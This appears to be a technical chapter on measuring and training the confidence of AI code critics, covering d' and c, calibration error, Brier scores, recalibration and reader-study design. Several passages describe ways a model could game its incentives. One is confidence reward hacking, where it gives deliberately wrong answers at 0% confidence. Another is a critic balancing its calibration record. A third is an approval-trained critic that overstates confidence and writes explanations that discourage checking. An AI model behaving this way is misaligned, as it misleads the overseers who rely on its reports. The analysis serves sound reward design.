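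In the example, comparing each of the three errors with the highest false mark on each of the two sound changes gives six comparisons. The error the critic found wins both of its comparisons. Each of the two missed errors loses to change 3 and ties with change 4, which also has no marks. With ties counted as half, the score is 3 out of 6, or 0.5. A critic that never objected would also score 0.5, since all six comparisons would be ties.

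An item with many errors can dominate this figure. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* avoids the problem by giving each case a total weight of one, divided equally among its lesions. With this weighting, the critic in the example scores 0.44, because the one error it found splits its item's weight with another error.

An objection that matches no known error may still be right. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, therefore reports the share of known bugs that a reviewer found separately from the share of its comments that were useful. A language model judges usefulness and counts style suggestions as useful, so the second figure is a looser measure than precision.

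### Sharper or just more suspicious

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can hide large differences between critics. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes contain errors. The critic in the running example catches 40 of them and raises 95 false alarms, so it is right about 895 changes (40 flawed and 855 sound). A second critic that catches only 21 errors but raises only 76 false alarms is also right about 895. A program that never objects is right about 950, although it catches no errors.

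Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, replaces accuracy with two numbers. One describes how well a judge can tell two kinds of case apart, and the other how readily the judge objects. The theory assumes that every change gives the critic some amount of evidence of an error. For sound changes the amounts form a bell curve, and for flawed changes they form a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The critic objects whenever the evidence exceeds its decision criterion. The two numbers are

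d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The hit rate is also called sensitivity, although psychologists use "sensitivity" for d'. The function z turns a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28.

For the running critic, d' is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, so the centres of the two bell curves are 2.12 standard deviations apart. Its c is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2 = 0.22, which puts its criterion slightly above the midpoint between the centres. A positive c means the critic is cautious and needs more evidence before it objects, while a negative c means it is suspicious.

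The second critic has a d' of 1.20 and a c of 0.80. It is much worse at recognising errors than the running critic, but it reaches the same accuracy by objecting less often. If the running critic lowered its threshold until it caught 90% of errors, with false alarms on 20% of sound changes, its d' would still be 2.12 and its c would be −0.22. Its accuracy would fall from 89.5% to 80.5%, even though it could tell flawed changes from sound ones as well as before.

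Shen's experiment has an example of each kind of change. The researchers ran Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, at three settings for how much work it does before answering. The values of d' and c are calculated here from the published counts.

| Effort | Wrong changes rejected (of 55) | Correct changes rejected (of 35) | Verdicts right (of 90) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 2 | 45 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
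| Medium | 20 | 7 | 48 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| High | 27 | 4 | 58 | 1.13 | 0.59 |

From low to medium effort, Haiku caught eight more wrong changes and its accuracy rose, but d' fell. It rejected changes more readily without getting better at distinguishing wrong ones from correct ones. From medium to high effort, it caught seven more wrong changes with three fewer false alarms, and d' rose while c hardly changed. The numbers are too small to establish whether d' really changed, since each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4. Shen and colleagues also counted garbled verdicts as rejections, which may account for up to three of the rejections at medium effort.

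### Where d' is unreliable

A critic that catches every error has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of cases for each. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* takes this correction from Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), and the figures for Haiku include it. The corrected d' depends on the size of the test. A critic that makes no mistakes gets a d' of 4.6 on 48 flawed and 48 sound items, and 6.2 on 480 of each.

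d' can separate critics with the same sensitivity. With the prompt that mentioned sound backtests, three of the four models that Ulesov and colleagues tested found all 48 errors. Of these, DeepSeek V4 Flash raised no false alarms on the 48 sound versions, GPT-4.1 mini raised 8 and GPT-4o mini raised 38. Their corrected d' values are 4.6, 3.3 and 1.5.

The two bell curves may also have different widths, and then d' changes with the threshold even if the critic's ability doesn't. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well three small language models' internal probabilities separated their right answers from their wrong ones on factual questions. The widths differed in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature. A plot of z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) has a slope of 1 if the widths are equal, and the slopes for the models trained to follow instructions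 were between 0.52 and 0.65. If the running critic had a slope of 0.6, lowering its threshold to a 20% false-alarm rate would give a sensitivity of 87% instead of the 90% expected with equal widths, and its d' would drop from 2.12 to 1.95.

One version of d' allows for unequal widths, but it depends on a fitted model and can also go wrong. Using that version, Cacioli concludes that Mistral-7B separated right answers from wrong ones better than Llama-3-8B did (1.97 against 1.39). The area under the ROC curve, which doesn't assume bell curves, gives the opposite order (0.71 against 0.77). Cacioli also warns that the Mistral figure changes a lot with how the scores are grouped. When d' and the area disagree like this, the tester should look at the ROC curves before calling either critic better.

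### An audit of five language models

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used d' and c to study how language models judge work that comes with an account of how it was checked. The paper calls the models overseers, though they did a critic's job of accepting or rejecting another AI's work. Each of the 19 tasks was a request for a restaurant that met several criteria, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. An AI assistant recommended a restaurant that either met every criterion or violated exactly one. The model under test saw the candidates, the recommendation and some customer reviews, which always included one that revealed the violation.

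The researchers varied the assistant's account of its work. Some recommendations came with no account, some with a four-step summary, and some with a longer version that went through the criteria one by one. The longest version added a claim that the assistant had re-examined one criterion, which in flawed recommendations was the violated one. The researchers also varied whether each review included the name of the restaurant it described. Five models judged every combination three times, and 4,551 of the 4,560 judgements were usable.

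Chen and colleagues had wondered whether a thorough-looking account would make the models gullible. It didn't. The models caught 99.3% of the errors with no account and 100% with the longest one, and in 98% of these rejections they named the right criterion. What increased was the rejection of good recommendations. With unlabelled reviews, false alarms rose as follows:

| Model | No account | Longest account |
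|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 37% |

The rise was not statistically clear for the two Claude models. Across all five models, accuracy fell from 80% to 70% and c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while d' rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models were no worse at recognising errors and had only become more inclined to report an error.

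That conclusion is probably too firm, because a few misses can change d' a lot when nearly every error is caught. With unlabelled reviews, the models judged about 285 flawed recommendations at each level of detail. They missed about four with no account and none with the longest. If they had also missed four with the longest, d' would have fallen to about 1.9 instead of rising. False alarms rose by 21 percentage points, while detection was already almost perfect and had almost no room to improve. These data are too imprecise to establish whether discrimination stayed the same.

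In about 60% of the false alarms on reviews without restaurant names, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated that reason and reduced false alarms in every model. But Qwen's false alarm rate still rose from 25% to 65% as the account got longer. In many of the remaining rejections, a criterion was treated as violated because no review confirmed it.

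Stated confidence was little help in the worst case, Qwen, which averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower for wrong rejections than for correct acceptances, so an overseer could have used it to find some of the false alarms. Ulesov and colleagues found a similar problem with their backtests, where the models raised false alarms on 35% of the sound versions even among verdicts with a stated confidence above 85%.

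The audit covers only 19 restaurant tasks, and the evidence of the error was always on the screen. A persuasive account might still hide an error that takes work to uncover, such as a bug that appears only when two parts of a program run together. Five models are also too few to show why some become suspicious more easily than others. Still, AI coding agents often describe their changes at length, and a critic's false-alarm rate on bare code may change when the code comes with such a description. Testers can check this by running the critic on the same changes with and without the description.

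### Checking stated confidence

If the critic gives a confidence with each objection, the answer key also shows whether those confidences are accurate. This check covers only the objections the critic raised, so a critic can be perfectly calibrated on them and still miss most errors.

Suppose a critic makes 200 objections. It states a confidence of 90% for 100 of them, and 60 of those are right. It states a confidence of 60% for the other 100, and 54 of those are right. A reliability diagram plots the share that proved right against the stated confidence. A calibrated critic's points are all on the diagonal, where the two are equal. This critic's points, (90%, 60%) and (60%, 54%), are both below the diagonal, so it is overconfident.

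Expected calibration error, the most common summary of such a diagram, is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of objections in each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all objections) × |share right − average confidence|

Here it is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.18. Some of that could be chance. Even a perfectly calibrated critic would average about 0.03 with 200 objections like these, because the share of correct objections in each group varies from sample to sample.

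The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome across individual objections, where the outcome is 1 for a right objection and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the 90% group, the 60 right objections contribute 0.01 each and the 40 wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 33. The 60% group contributes 54 × 0.16 + 46 × 0.36 = 25.2. The Brier score is therefore 58.2/200 = 0.291.

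The score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share right, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far each group's share right differs from the overall share, which is 57% here. Uncertainty depends only on that overall share and equals 0.57 × 0.43. The table shows the effect of restating the critic's 90% as 60% and its 60% as 54%.

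| | As stated | Restated |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.18 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.0468 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2451 | 0.2451 |
| Brier score | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Restating the confidence removes the calibration error on these objections. The next section considers whether it would also work on new ones. The ranking of the objections is unchanged, so the area under the ROC curve is still 0.53. This is the chance that a right objection has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and it is barely better than the 0.5 expected from random ranking. If the critic had said 57% for every objection, its Brier score would have been 0.245, almost as good as the 0.244 it gets with the restated confidence.

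Calibration also varies with the difficulty of the test. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two AI answers was better and how confident they were. For one model, J1-Llama-8B, the calibration error was 0.263 on a hard set of questions and 0.007 on an easier one. The researchers attribute this difference to habitual overconfidence, which looks like good calibration when the models are nearly always right.

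### How calibration error can mislead

The example had only two levels of confidence. When a critic uses many, testers usually sort the objections into bins, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of objections that are right. The measured error depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a critic states 100 objections at 90% confidence, of which 80 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 70 are right. With separate bins, the calibration error is 0.10. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, the average confidence and the share right are both 75%, so the error is zero.

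Narrower bins don't always solve the problem, because each bin holds fewer objections and so is more subject to chance variation. If a perfectly calibrated critic made 200 objections at 20 levels of confidence between 50% and 100%, its measured error would be about 0.1 from chance alone. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that binned estimates can be too high or too low, and that adding bins doesn't always improve them.

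*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) explains that no method can estimate calibration error accurately in every case, however large the sample. A critic could alternate between overconfidence and underconfidence at neighbouring confidence levels, in a pattern too fine for any sample to reveal. The paper's method sorts the objections by confidence instead of grouping them into bins. It subtracts the confidence from the outcome for each objection, multiplies each difference by its neighbour's, and averages the products. If the critic is calibrated, the differences average zero at every confidence level, so the products also average zero. Where the critic is overconfident, neighbouring differences are both negative on average, so their products are positive on average. On average, the resulting estimate never overstates the squared calibration error, and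 it is close to the true value if the error changes smoothly with confidence.

Another weakness is that a developer can lower a critic's calibration error by making its confidence less informative. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an extreme example. Suppose the true chance that each objection is right is somewhere between one third and two thirds, and the critic knows it exactly. If it reports these chances, nearly every objection has a different confidence level. Without bins, each level is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the calibration error is at least one third. If the critic says 50% every time, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of objections grows. Hartline, Hu and Wu prove that replacing every prediction with the average prediction never gives a worse result on any calibration measure known before theirs.

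A critic that learns the outcomes as it goes could also cheat by balancing its record. Suppose it has stated 50% for 100 objections and 53 of them were right. It could then state 50% for six objections that it knows are wrong, so that exactly half of the 106 are right. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no sound calibration measure can completely remove the incentive to misreport when predictions are made one at a time. A measure can remove that incentive when all the predictions come before any outcome, as on a fixed test set. Hartline and colleagues propose one that splits the predictions into two bins at a random point, squares the total error in each bin, and averages over all possible splits. The expected value of this measure is lowest when the critic reports the true probabilities.

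The Brier score, for which lower is better, has the same property. If an objection has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives the best expected score, 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, recommend scores of this kind for AI agents that estimate their chance of success, because neither calibration error nor the area under the ROC curve measures both calibration and discrimination.

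A good Brier score doesn't guarantee a useful critic either, especially when errors are rare. Critic A from the earlier example, which gave every change a 5% chance of an error, has a Brier score of 0.0475. Critic B, which gave flawed changes 99% and sound ones 90%, has a score of 0.77. Critic A is far better by this measure, even though critic B has the larger area under the ROC curve.

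## Correcting and training the critic's confidence

In the reliability-diagram example, restating the critic's 90% as 60% and its 60% as 54% removed its calibration error on the 200 objections in the sample. Some error would return on new objections of the same kind, because the 60% and 54% are shares estimated from only 100 objections each and would typically miss the true share by about 4 percentage points. Correcting the critic's confidence is harder for objections of a different kind, such as those from another codebase or from a team that makes fewer errors.

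### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence number is to ask the critic for a percentage. This adds a few words to the output and works with any model, but the percentages tend to be too high.

A developer can also estimate the critic's confidence from token probabilities. A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the developer can compare the probabilities of "flawed" and "sound". This takes almost no extra computation where the model's provider reveals the probabilities, but it works poorly for models that reason at length first. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that such a model has usually settled on an answer before writing it down, which inflates the probability of the final words.

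Another option is to run the critic ten times and count how often it reaches the same verdict, which takes ten times the compute. With written objections, someone also has to decide whether two differently worded comments make the same point. A critic with a systematic error may repeat it in all ten runs.

The last option is a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into a confidence score. A probe takes very little compute to run, but the developer needs access to the activations and a set of verdicts labelled right or wrong. The developer may need to refit the probe if the model changes.

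Radharapu and colleagues compared three of these sources on judge models, which pick the better of two AI answers. They fitted their probes to minimise the Brier score on 12,700 answer pairs with a known correct answer and 10,200 with a human preference. They tested the probes on held-out pairs and on two collections not used for fitting, JudgeBench (620 pairs) and RewardBench (about 3,000). The table shows the calibration error for one judge, Qwen 32B.

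| Source of confidence | Held-out pairs with a correct answer | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| Agreement among 10 samples | 0.145 | 0.276 | 0.035 |
| Probe | 0.028 | 0.059 | 0.106 |

For all six judges of conventional design, the probe had the lowest error on the first two collections but a higher error than the stated percentage on RewardBench. RewardBench is the easy set, so the judges' habitual overconfidence looks like good calibration there, and the researchers consider the probe too cautious on it.

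The comparison is tilted towards the probe, because the probe learned from thousands of labelled verdicts and the stated percentages weren't corrected using any. The probe was barely better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. On JudgeBench, Qwen 32B's area under the ROC curve was 0.71 with the probe and 0.69 with the stated percentage. A standard token-probability score reached 0.51, about the same as guessing. So most of the probe's advantage came from confidence levels that better matched how often verdicts were right, and very little came from better ranking. A developer with the same labels could probably get much of that advantage by correcting the stated percentages, which doesn't require access to the activations.

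### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The usual corrections work on log-odds. A confidence q has odds q/(1 − q), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number T, and Platt scaling multiplies them by one number and adds another:

temperature scaling: corrected log-odds = stated log-odds / T

Platt scaling: corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

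The developer chooses the T, or the a and b, that best fit a set of labelled objections. Isotonic regression replaces each level of stated confidence with the share of objections at that level that proved right, without using a fixed formula. It merges neighbouring levels wherever the higher one had a lower share right.

For the critic with 200 objections, the best temperature is about 5.2, which lowers a confidence of 90% to 60% and one of 60% to 52%. Platt scaling (a = 0.14, b = 0.10) and isotonic regression both give exactly 60% and 54%. Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of objections, as does Platt scaling when a is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order of two objections.

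Temperature scaling cannot bring a stated confidence from above 50% to below it, however large T is, and this limitation matters for critics. In the running example, only 30% of the objections were right. If that critic said 80% every time, temperature scaling could lower the 80% only to just above 50%. Platt scaling can lower it to 30% because b shifts every number in the same direction.

More flexible corrections need more labels. Temperature scaling uses every label to estimate one number, while isotonic regression divides the labels among confidence levels. An estimated share near one half has a standard error of about 12 percentage points with 16 labels, 5 with 100 and 2.5 with 400, so estimating ten levels with a standard error of about 5 points each would take around 1,000 labels.

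### Adjusting for a different base rate

A critic calibrated on a test set with many errors is overconfident in real work, where errors are rarer. When only the error rate has changed, a developer can correct for this without new labels.

As with the thousand code changes, what the critic sees in an item multiplies the prior odds (the odds before review, which depend only on the base rate) by how many times more common that evidence is in flawed items than in sound ones. To move a calibrated confidence to a new setting, the developer divides out the old prior odds and multiplies by the new ones:

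new odds = stated odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds).

If half of the test set was flawed and the critic assigns an 80% probability to a flaw, its odds are 4 to 1. The prior odds in the test set were 1 to 1, so the evidence is 4 times as common in flawed items as in sound ones. Where 5% of changes are flawed, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. The same correction turns 95% into 50% and 99% into 84%.

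The same calculation may explain part of the probe's problems on RewardBench. If a probe was trained on a judge that was right 70% of the time, and the judge is right 90% of the time on easier material, the probe's 80% confidence should be corrected to 94%.

The formula assumes that the mix of flawed and sound items changes between the two settings, but the distribution of the critic's scores for each kind of item does not. Planted errors can break this assumption. Suppose the critic gives a score of 80% to 40% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound items, which is where the ratio of 4 comes from. If real errors are subtler and only 20% of them get that score, the ratio is 2, and the correct figure at a 5% base rate is just under 10% instead of 17%. Scores for sound items can also change, for example if long descriptions of the code raise them, much as long accounts raised suspicion in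 Chen's restaurant experiment.

### Carrying a correction to other work

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested corrections fitted on one kind of work and used on another. Their judges read an answer and gave a probability that it was correct. The answers came from eight domains, including school mathematics, code, summaries and yes/no questions, with 40 items in each. The main experiment used eight small open models as judges and every ordered pair of domains, giving 448 transfers. In each transfer, they fitted the correction on 24 items from the first domain and tested it on 24 items from the second. They kept the second domain's other 16 items to test the effect of having a few labels from that domain.

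The average Brier scores below are calculated from the published changes.

| Correction | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | |
| Platt scaling, first domain | 0.362 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, first domain | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, first domain | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, seven other domains pooled | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt scaling plus base-rate correction | 0.437 | 49% |
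| Platt scaling, 16 local labels | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 local labels | 0.243 | 9% |

Correcting the judges' confidence with sixteen labels from the right domain worked better than any correction derived from other domains. The original confidences were so bad that temperature scaling helped mainly by pulling them towards 50%. This made the judges less misleading, but their corrected confidence was hardly more informative than assigning 50% to every answer, which would score 0.25.

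The base-rate correction did worst, making the score worse in about half of the transfers. The researchers conclude that real domains differ in more than their base rates. In simulations where only the base rate changed, the correction improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 when it had to estimate the new base rate, and to 0.173 when it was given the true one. In the real transfers, it had to estimate the base rate from 16 unlabelled scores, which would have been difficult even if nothing else had differed between domains. The result is therefore a reason for caution about estimating the base rate from the critic's own scores. A team that knows from its records that about 5% of its changes are flawed is in a better position, though it still has to assume that flawed items look the same in both domains, and that sound items do too.

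Corrections fitted on another domain did more harm to better judges. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain made the score worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the audit, scored 0.232 before correction, where lower is better. Scaling from another domain worsened its score to 0.284, while scaling on 16 local labels improved it to 0.180 and harmed none of the 56 transfers. This is only one model, but it is closer than the small ones to what a software team would use.

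It is also hard to predict which transfers will fail. The harm from Platt scaling had a correlation of only 0.25 with the obvious warning sign, a large difference between the two domains in the share of correct answers. The 95% interval included zero, and the correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain without labels from it or some assumption about it. For example, if every item in the new domain gets the same score, the unlabelled data will look identical whether 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. Whatever confidence a method gives will then be at least 25 points off in one of the two cases.

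Correcting the confidence can even make decisions worse if the threshold isn't updated. In one test, the rule was to accept any answer with at least 50% confidence. Platt scaling pushed many scores below that threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision loss rose from 0.51 to 0.73. A team that recalibrates its critic has to revisit every rule that uses the old scores.

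### Different corrections for different cases

A single correction can also fail within one domain. Suppose a critic assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 objections to Python code, of which 95 are right, and to each of 100 objections to configuration files, of which 65 are right. Overall, 160 of the 200 objections are right, or 80%, so the critic looks calibrated, and temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression would all leave the 80% unchanged. But for an engineer who works only on configuration files, that confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

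Multicalibration requires confidence to be accurate within many groups at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that choose between two answers. Such judges are known to favour answers because of their position or length, or because they came from a model in the judge's own family. The method, CallM, uses the judge's stated confidence and a numerical summary of how the two answers differ to find groups of cases where the confidence is wrong, without anyone having to name the groups in advance. It then corrects the confidence in each group.

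The largest of the five datasets contained 73,900 comparisons on safety-related prompts. Among groups defined by the relative length of the two answers, the worst calibration error was 22.5%. Temperature scaling lowered it to 19.8% and Platt scaling to 18.6%. CallM lowered it to 5.6%, and to 2.8% when the researchers gave it information about length and the other known biases. Temperature scaling did better against position bias, cutting the error from 12.3% to 5.6%, but CallM cut it to 2.8%. CallM outperformed both global corrections in all 14 combinations of dataset and bias.

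Unlike a global correction, CallM can assign different confidences to two cases with the same stated confidence, so it can also change how cases are ranked. On the same dataset, the judge agreed with the human preference 63% of the time before correction, 64% after temperature scaling and 69% after CallM.

CallM needs a lot of labels. On the smallest dataset, with 709 comparisons, it reduced the position error only from 15.9% to 13.4%. A software team with a few hundred checked objections could perhaps fit separate corrections for two or three large groups, such as programming languages or security objections, but could not search through thousands of possible groups. In four of the datasets, the labels were human preferences, so CallM made the judge better at predicting what people would choose, and people can favour long answers too.

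### Rewarding honest confidence

These corrections all leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train the model to state better-calibrated confidence, but most research on this has been on question-answering models rather than critics.

Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The standard reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p whether the model states 50% confidence or 100%, so this reward doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately.

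Damani and colleagues add the Brier score to the reward. If the model states a confidence q,

reward = 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

The expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², which simplifies to

expected reward = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, reporting 60% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.36, while reporting 90% gives 0.27.

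Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn −0.24 on average. The model could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong with 0% confidence, which earns zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and reports that it can happen in training on ordinary datasets. The paper also shows that the Brier penalty is safe as long as its weight is no greater than that of the correctness reward. At twice the weight, an honest answer with a 40% chance of being correct earns −0.08 on average, which is again less than the zero earned by a deliberate mistake.

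Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
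|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, so it must have been stating nearly 100% confidence for almost every answer. Training with the calibration reward fixed this but lowered accuracy by about one point. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced its calibration error to 0.34.

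On unfamiliar questions, the model trained with the calibration reward still had an error of 0.21, so a team would still need to check the critic's confidence on the team's own work. A separate model trained on labelled answers did nearly as well (0.24), though running two models takes more compute.

Later experiments found a similar problem with unfamiliar questions. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a Brier reward reduced calibration error on trivia questions from 0.42 to 0.16. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, the error went from 0.32 to 0.33. The area under the ROC curve for the mathematics questions did rise, from 0.54 to 0.67, so the model had learned something about which answers to doubt. Its confidence scores were still poorly calibrated, but a few labelled mathematics questions might have been enough to correct them.

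Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and add two penalties to Damani's reward. One applies when the answer is correct but the two confidences differ, and the other when the answer is wrong but the model was confident in its reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of questions. The calibration error was 0.48 with the correctness reward, 0.22 with Damani's and 0.17 with theirs. Their reward also gave slightly higher accuracy than either of the others.

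Some of that gain may come from a push towards caution, because with the extra penalties, stating honest confidence no longer maximises the model's expected reward. If both penalties have weight w and the model has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is p / (1 + w·p(1 − p)), which is below p unless p is 0 or 1. With w = 1, a model with a 60% chance of being correct should say 48%. That helps a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, but it would hurt one that was already calibrated. Tan and colleagues describe rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence but are still highest on average when the model states its honest confidence, which is a safer way to make a model cautious.

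Developers can also train a model on written feedback about its confidence. *CritiCal* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a smaller model on about 2,000 comments in which GPT-4o assessed whether that model's stated confidence suited its reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the calibration error fell from 0.226 to 0.179 on yes/no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, but hardly changed on simple factual ones (0.195 to 0.194). The method uses critiques only as training material, and the models it trains answer questions rather than write critiques.

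### Training a critic

A critic that must give a verdict on every item is easier to train to report honest confidence than a model that answers questions. The model can score well by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting 0% confidence in it. The critic gains nothing from this trick because it can't choose which code to judge or change whether that code works. Somebody else wrote the code, and tests decide whether it works. A proper scoring rule is therefore enough by itself to train the critic's confidence.

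*ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) trains a code critic that reads a program, writes a short diagnosis, and then produces a verdict token. The token's probability serves as the critic's confidence that the program will pass its tests. Training rewards a high probability for the verdict that the tests confirm. It also pushes the critic to score working programs above failing ones and to name the type of failure. On held-out programs, the calibration error was 0.213 for a critic that was only prompted and 0.061 for the trained one. This is the most direct evidence that training can calibrate a code critic. The area under the ROC curve also rose from 0.60 to 0.73, which means the trained critic was better at telling working programs from failing ones, an improvement no global correction can make. But the critic learned alongside the model that wrote the programs, and the results don't show how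 it would do on code by people or other models. Its confidence also covers only whether a program passes its tests, and a program that passes can still contain errors.

A critic that writes its own objections is more like a model answering questions, except that the model must answer each question once, while the critic can raise any number of objections. If each objection earned Damani's reward and silence earned nothing, an objection with a chance p of being right would earn p² on average. This is never negative, so the critic would do best by raising every objection it could think of, each with an accurate but usually very low confidence. Its calibration would be excellent, but its overseer would have hundreds of comments to read. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each objection would prevent this. With a penalty of 0.09, for example, only objections with more than a 30% chance of being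 right would have a positive expected reward.

### The trouble with rewarding approval

Computing any of these rewards requires knowing whether the critic was right. Where there are no tests to run, developers could reward each objection that the overseer accepts. That would give the critic an incentive to express whatever level of confidence gets its objections accepted, even if it doesn't match how often they are correct, though none of these experiments tested this effect.

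Suppose an objection has a 40% chance of being right. A busy overseer investigates every objection with a stated confidence below 80%, but only half of those above 80%, and accepts the rest on trust. When the overseer investigates, it always judges correctly. If the critic honestly says 40%, the overseer accepts the objection 40% of the time. If the critic says 90%, the overseer accepts it 70% of the time: 50% on trust and 20% after investigation. Rewarding the critic when its objections are accepted would therefore teach it to say 90%. It would also teach the critic to write explanations that discourage checking, because they would be accepted more often than explanations that invite it.

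Adding a Brier penalty doesn't help if an objection still counts as right whenever the overseer accepts it. The critic would then learn to predict how likely the overseer is to agree, so "90%" would mean a 90% chance of agreement. Its confidence would look well calibrated in the team's records, because they would count false objections as correct if the overseer had accepted them. The critic would also still get more reward by being more persuasive, since its best expected reward is p², where p is now the chance of agreement.

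Training the critic's confidence on test results and planted errors avoids rewarding persuasive writing, because a convincing explanation doesn't change them. For objections that neither can settle, a team could have a second person investigate a random sample and train only on those results. This person wouldn't see the critic's stated confidence or the overseer's decision, but would still read the objection, so the incentive to write persuasively would weaken but not disappear.

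## Testing overseers with and without the critic

A critic with well-calibrated confidence may still not improve decisions. Engineers may dismiss its correct objections, accept its false ones, or stop looking for other errors once they have read its comments. To find out whether the critic helps, a team needs a reader study in which people judge work with known errors, both with and without it.

### Designing the study

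The testers collect flawed and sound code changes and run the critic once on each, so that every engineer sees the same comments. They recruit several engineers who resemble the intended users. Each engineer judges every change twice, once with the critic's comments and once without. The two sessions are several weeks apart, so that the engineers remember less of the first, and each session presents the changes in a new random order. The engineers record their verdict, the location of any error, their confidence and the time they took. They get no feedback until both sessions are over, because otherwise they would know the answers the second time.

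The testers also need the critic's own score on the same changes, because engineers may do better with the critic than without it but still do worse than the critic alone. RSNA, a society of radiologists, released a chart that shows this comparison with separate ROC curves for radiologists alone, radiologists with AI support and the AI alone.

Half of the engineers should start with the critic and half without it. Suppose the critic raises accuracy by *a*, and seeing a change for the second time raises it by *p*. If everyone works without the critic first, accuracy is *a* + *p* higher with the critic than without it, and the testers can't separate the two effects. For engineers who use the critic first, the difference is *a* − *p*, so averaging the two groups' differences gives *a*.

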